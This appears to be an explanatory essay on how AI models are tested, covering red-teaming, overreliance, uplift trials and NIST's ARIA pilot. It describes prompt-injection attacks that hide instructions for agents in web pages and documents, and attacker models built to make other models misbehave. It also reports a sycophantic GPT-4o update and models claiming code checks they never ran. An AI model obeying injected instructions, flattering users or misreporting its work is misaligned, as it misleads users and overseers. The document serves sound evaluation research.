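The testers were hand-picked specialists, paid online workers, visitors to an event, or other language models. The online workers and event visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Specialists had far more freedom, and two developers reported red-teaming their models for six or seven months before release. OpenAI began recruiting specialists to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System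 Card*, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, acknowledges that most of these experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It adds that this way of recruiting probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

Someone then has to decide whether each output is harmful. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people may disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone would call harmful, such as leaking private information. Grading software tends to detect only the kinds of offence in its training examples.

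All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. Developers instead proposed or made changes, often describing them in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they worked. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own team may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, while outside testers usually lack the power to stop one. Only three exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those led to publication of the full set of attacks, 38,961 in total.

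Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much. But they found that each exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss, so they want developers to use red-teaming alongside other methods. Their evidence comes from what companies had disclosed by early 2024, and companies may have done more in private.

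### Rare harms and common mistakes

Suppose that each attempt has an independent probability *p* of producing a particular harmful output. The chance that *n* attempts produce it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a fault, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it and 5,000 have a 99% chance. Red-teamers therefore make many attempts and look for unusual prompts that are more likely to trigger it. A single success proves that the fault exists and gives the developer something to fix.

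To estimate how often people accept an AI's mistakes, researchers need to study ordinary users making ordinary requests, and count both the errors they catch and the errors they miss. In the formula for team accuracy, the share of tasks on which the AI is wrong and the person doesn't correct it is (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *w* is the share of its errors that the person corrects. A red team's success rate is a poor estimate of 1 − *a* because the testers choose prompts that make the model fail. It provides no estimate of *w* because the testers expect bad output and are looking for it.

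For example, suppose that red-teamers can produce a harmful output in 30% of attempts, that ordinary users encounter it once in a million answers, and that 2% of ordinary answers contain a wrong figure, which users miss half the time. (These numbers are invented.) In a million answers, users would encounter the harmful output once and accept 10,000 wrong figures. Nobody could predict those 10,000 errors from the 30% success rate, though the red team's work could still be worthwhile if the one harmful output did more damage than all the wrong figures.

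A red team could also search for mistakes that people are likely to miss. It would have to show the outputs to people who did not know about the errors, as Qazi and colleagues did when they planted errors in medical advice.

### Automated attackers

Developers have since automated much more of this search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, that generate prompts meant to make other models misbehave. OpenAI also trains its models to resist such attackers, so a test with the same attackers could be too easy. Half of the prompts in its fixed adversarial set therefore came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Other attackers adapt over several turns of conversation, and OpenAI checks whether attacks that worked on earlier models still work.

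Gray Swan, an outside company, tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks that hid instructions for an AI agent in a web page or document. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the scenarios were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, each attempt against Astra would have about a 0.6% chance of success.

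In OpenAI's own test of this kind of attack, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. At that rate, if attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The same score can therefore be adequate for a user who rarely encounters such an attack but inadequate for someone whom an attacker targets repeatedly.

The results can also have more direct consequences than in the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied. OpenAI now requires models of this class to pass certain tests before its staff can use them widely. These changes at a single company do not show how far the rest of the industry has moved.

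### What the GPT-4 system card warned about

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023, before the BCG experiment began. Besides deliberate misuse, the card discusses overreliance, which it defines as excessive trust that can lead to unnoticed mistakes. Users may stop looking for errors, supervise the model less than the task requires, or use it in subjects they don't know well enough to spot a mistake. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models improved, because errors would be harder to detect and people would check less.

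The consultants' lower accuracy on the brand case fits this description. But the warning included no estimate of how many errors users would miss, or of which tasks they would miss the most on. It listed unfamiliar subjects as a danger, whereas the consultants were working on the kind of case their own firm uses in job interviews.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims that went beyond a text it had received. But OpenAI warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because users would trust the models more. OpenAI measured GPT-4's errors but not how well users checked for them, so its figures cannot establish whether this happened with GPT-4.

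The remedies were also general. OpenAI asked companies that built products on GPT-4 to explain its limitations and remind users to evaluate its output critically. A similar warning did not help the BCG consultants on the brand case. GPT-4 also often hedged its answers, but some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that hedging might increase overreliance, because users came to trust a model that seemed cautious.

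### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy", and the *GPT-4 System Card* had mentioned it in a footnote two years earlier.

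OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour replies that agree with them.

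| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of ChatGPT users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test designed to measure sycophancy | None in the release process |

The expert testers had not explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

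This test included real users, but it measured what they liked, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Someone about to make a bad decision may give a thumbs-up to a reply that endorses it. Similarly, the suggestions that programmers accepted in *The RealHumanEval* were a better guide to what they found helpful than to what improved their work.

OpenAI does not report how often the expert testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so their unease about this one may be a weaker warning than it looks in hindsight. If they had doubts about half of all updates, their doubts about this one would have been weak evidence, and blocking every update they doubted would have delayed many good ones.

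OpenAI has since promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let users opt in to early versions of some updates. It still expects to find some subtle problems only after release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a problem that took a weekend to recognise could reach many of them.

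### A laboratory trial with novices

Unlike the tests of GPT-4o, which missed a problem, tests of biological knowledge may have exaggerated one. Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help people with little training do dangerous laboratory work. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biology and laboratory procedures, but a novice using a model would still have to ask the right questions, handle the equipment and notice when the advice was wrong.

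An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with AI than with ordinary tools. The largest one in a biology laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

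The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. They chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the models' safety filters were switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together represent the core of producing a virus in a laboratory. The staff who assessed the work did not know which participants had used AI.

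| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: completed the core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

(The forecasts came from subject experts and from people with a strong record of forecasting.)

So few people completed the core sequence that the result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled people's chances of finishing or cut them by about three-quarters. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

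The researchers planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of participants would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. The trial was too small for the success rates they found. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. A rough calculation from the nine people who finished gives an interval from 9 points lower to 6 points higher, which excludes a gain of that size. But the forecasters also expected the success rate to be 2.25 times as high with AI, and the trial doesn't exclude that. The trial is good evidence that these models did not enable a quarter of novices to finish, but weak evidence on whether they doubled a small chance of finishing.

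Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Analyzing all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

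Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is to novices because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. On one task, the models often gave incorrect details. Participants with access to AI requested their first materials for that task sooner, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

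Some participants barely used the AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for it to analyse. But people who used it more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped. Better training might have helped, since participants received only a four-hour introduction to language models.

The results apply to the models of mid-2025. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. The researchers warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could judge the AI's advice better.

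### Three kinds of test on the same applications

The episodes involving GPT-4, GPT-4o and biology each used different tests, so they can't show how often different tests agree. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme applies three kinds of test to the same applications. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing, which checks an application's claimed abilities; red-teaming, which tries to make it fail; and field testing, which examines how people normally use it.

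*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot. NIST used these harmless tasks to represent more serious ones. A plot spoiler, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information.

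NIST's (2025) published instructions show how the tests differ. For trip planning, the model test was a fixed set of questions, such as how to reach Baltimore's harbour by public transport. NIST told red-teamers to make the application give false travel information, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. It told field testers to imagine planning a trip and to continue until they had the information they needed. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the human testers answered questionnaires.

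NIST combined these judgements into risk scores, with a maximum of 10, and published three examples.

| Risk score | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 (3.04) | 3.55 (3.74) | 3.39 (3.41) |
| Field testing | 2.36 (2.13) | 4.29 (2.88) | 2.80 (2.84) |

(The figures in brackets are averages of the five judgements that annotators made in all three kinds of test. For model testing, they are the same as NIST's scores.)

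Each kind of test gave the highest risk score for one of the applications. Some of that disagreement comes from differences in the questions. On the five shared judgements, red-teaming always found more risk than field testing, as expected when testers try to cause trouble. Model testing found less risk than either for the trip planner and the TV guide, but much more for the meal planner. The fixed questions for the meal planner mentioned allergies and included a request for meat, "the more raw, the better", that few people planning a real meal would make.

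These examples suggest that a fixed set of questions can understate or overstate the problems that users encounter. They can't show how well one kind of test predicts another. Measuring that would require comparable scores for many applications, and NIST warns that the three columns are not comparable because each has a different application and task.

Field testers may also have missed a problem with the TV guide. Its risk score was zero based on their answers about whether they had seen spoilers, but 3.26 based on annotators' judgements of whether the application had broken its rules. Testers may not have recognised spoilers for series they hadn't watched. However, the annotators also counted it as a violation when the application withheld information it was allowed to give, which the question about spoilers did not cover.

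Even the annotators were often unsure. In the 964 risk assessments they made across the pilot, they found a violation in 185, found none in 445, and could not tell in 111. In the rest, their earlier answers meant they never reached the question.

NIST already collects much of the data needed to study overreliance. Field testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip, and annotators judged whether the advice was sound. In a larger trial, researchers could combine these responses to estimate how often people would act on bad advice. NIST says field testing can show what content people encounter and how often it helps or harms them.

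In another ARIA exercise, about 40 researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems in Virginia and found 139 new ways to make them fail, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The results had not been published when the article appeared, reportedly for political reasons.

### Errors that users reported

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra draw more on real use than its tests of GPT-4 did. To measure factual accuracy, the company took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's error. It then measured how often the new model made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which models were especially likely to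 make mistakes.

Both figures measure the AI's errors, not whether a user would notice them. They may also overstate progress, because a conversation enters the test only if a user noticed an error and reported it. Suppose an earlier model made 1,000 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and users reported 10% of the obvious ones and 1% of the subtle ones. The test would then contain 50 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones. A new model that avoided every obvious error but repeated every subtle one would repeat only 9% of the errors in the test, although it would still make half of the original 1,000. Counting any error in a reply reduces this problem, provided the graders can recognise subtle errors.

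Several other tests concern behaviour that affects how well people can check the AI. In one, OpenAI gave models coding tasks that might lead them to claim work or checks they had not done. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A programmer who believes the AI has tested the code has less reason to test it again, so fewer misleading claims could raise *w*. But OpenAI counted only the claims and did not measure how many people would believe them.

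OpenAI also tested a policy instructing the model to ask for the user's approval before actions such as making certain purchases. In simulated office work, the policy reduced the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. In a real office, the benefit would also depend on whether people read each request before approving it, and they may read less closely after approving many harmless ones.
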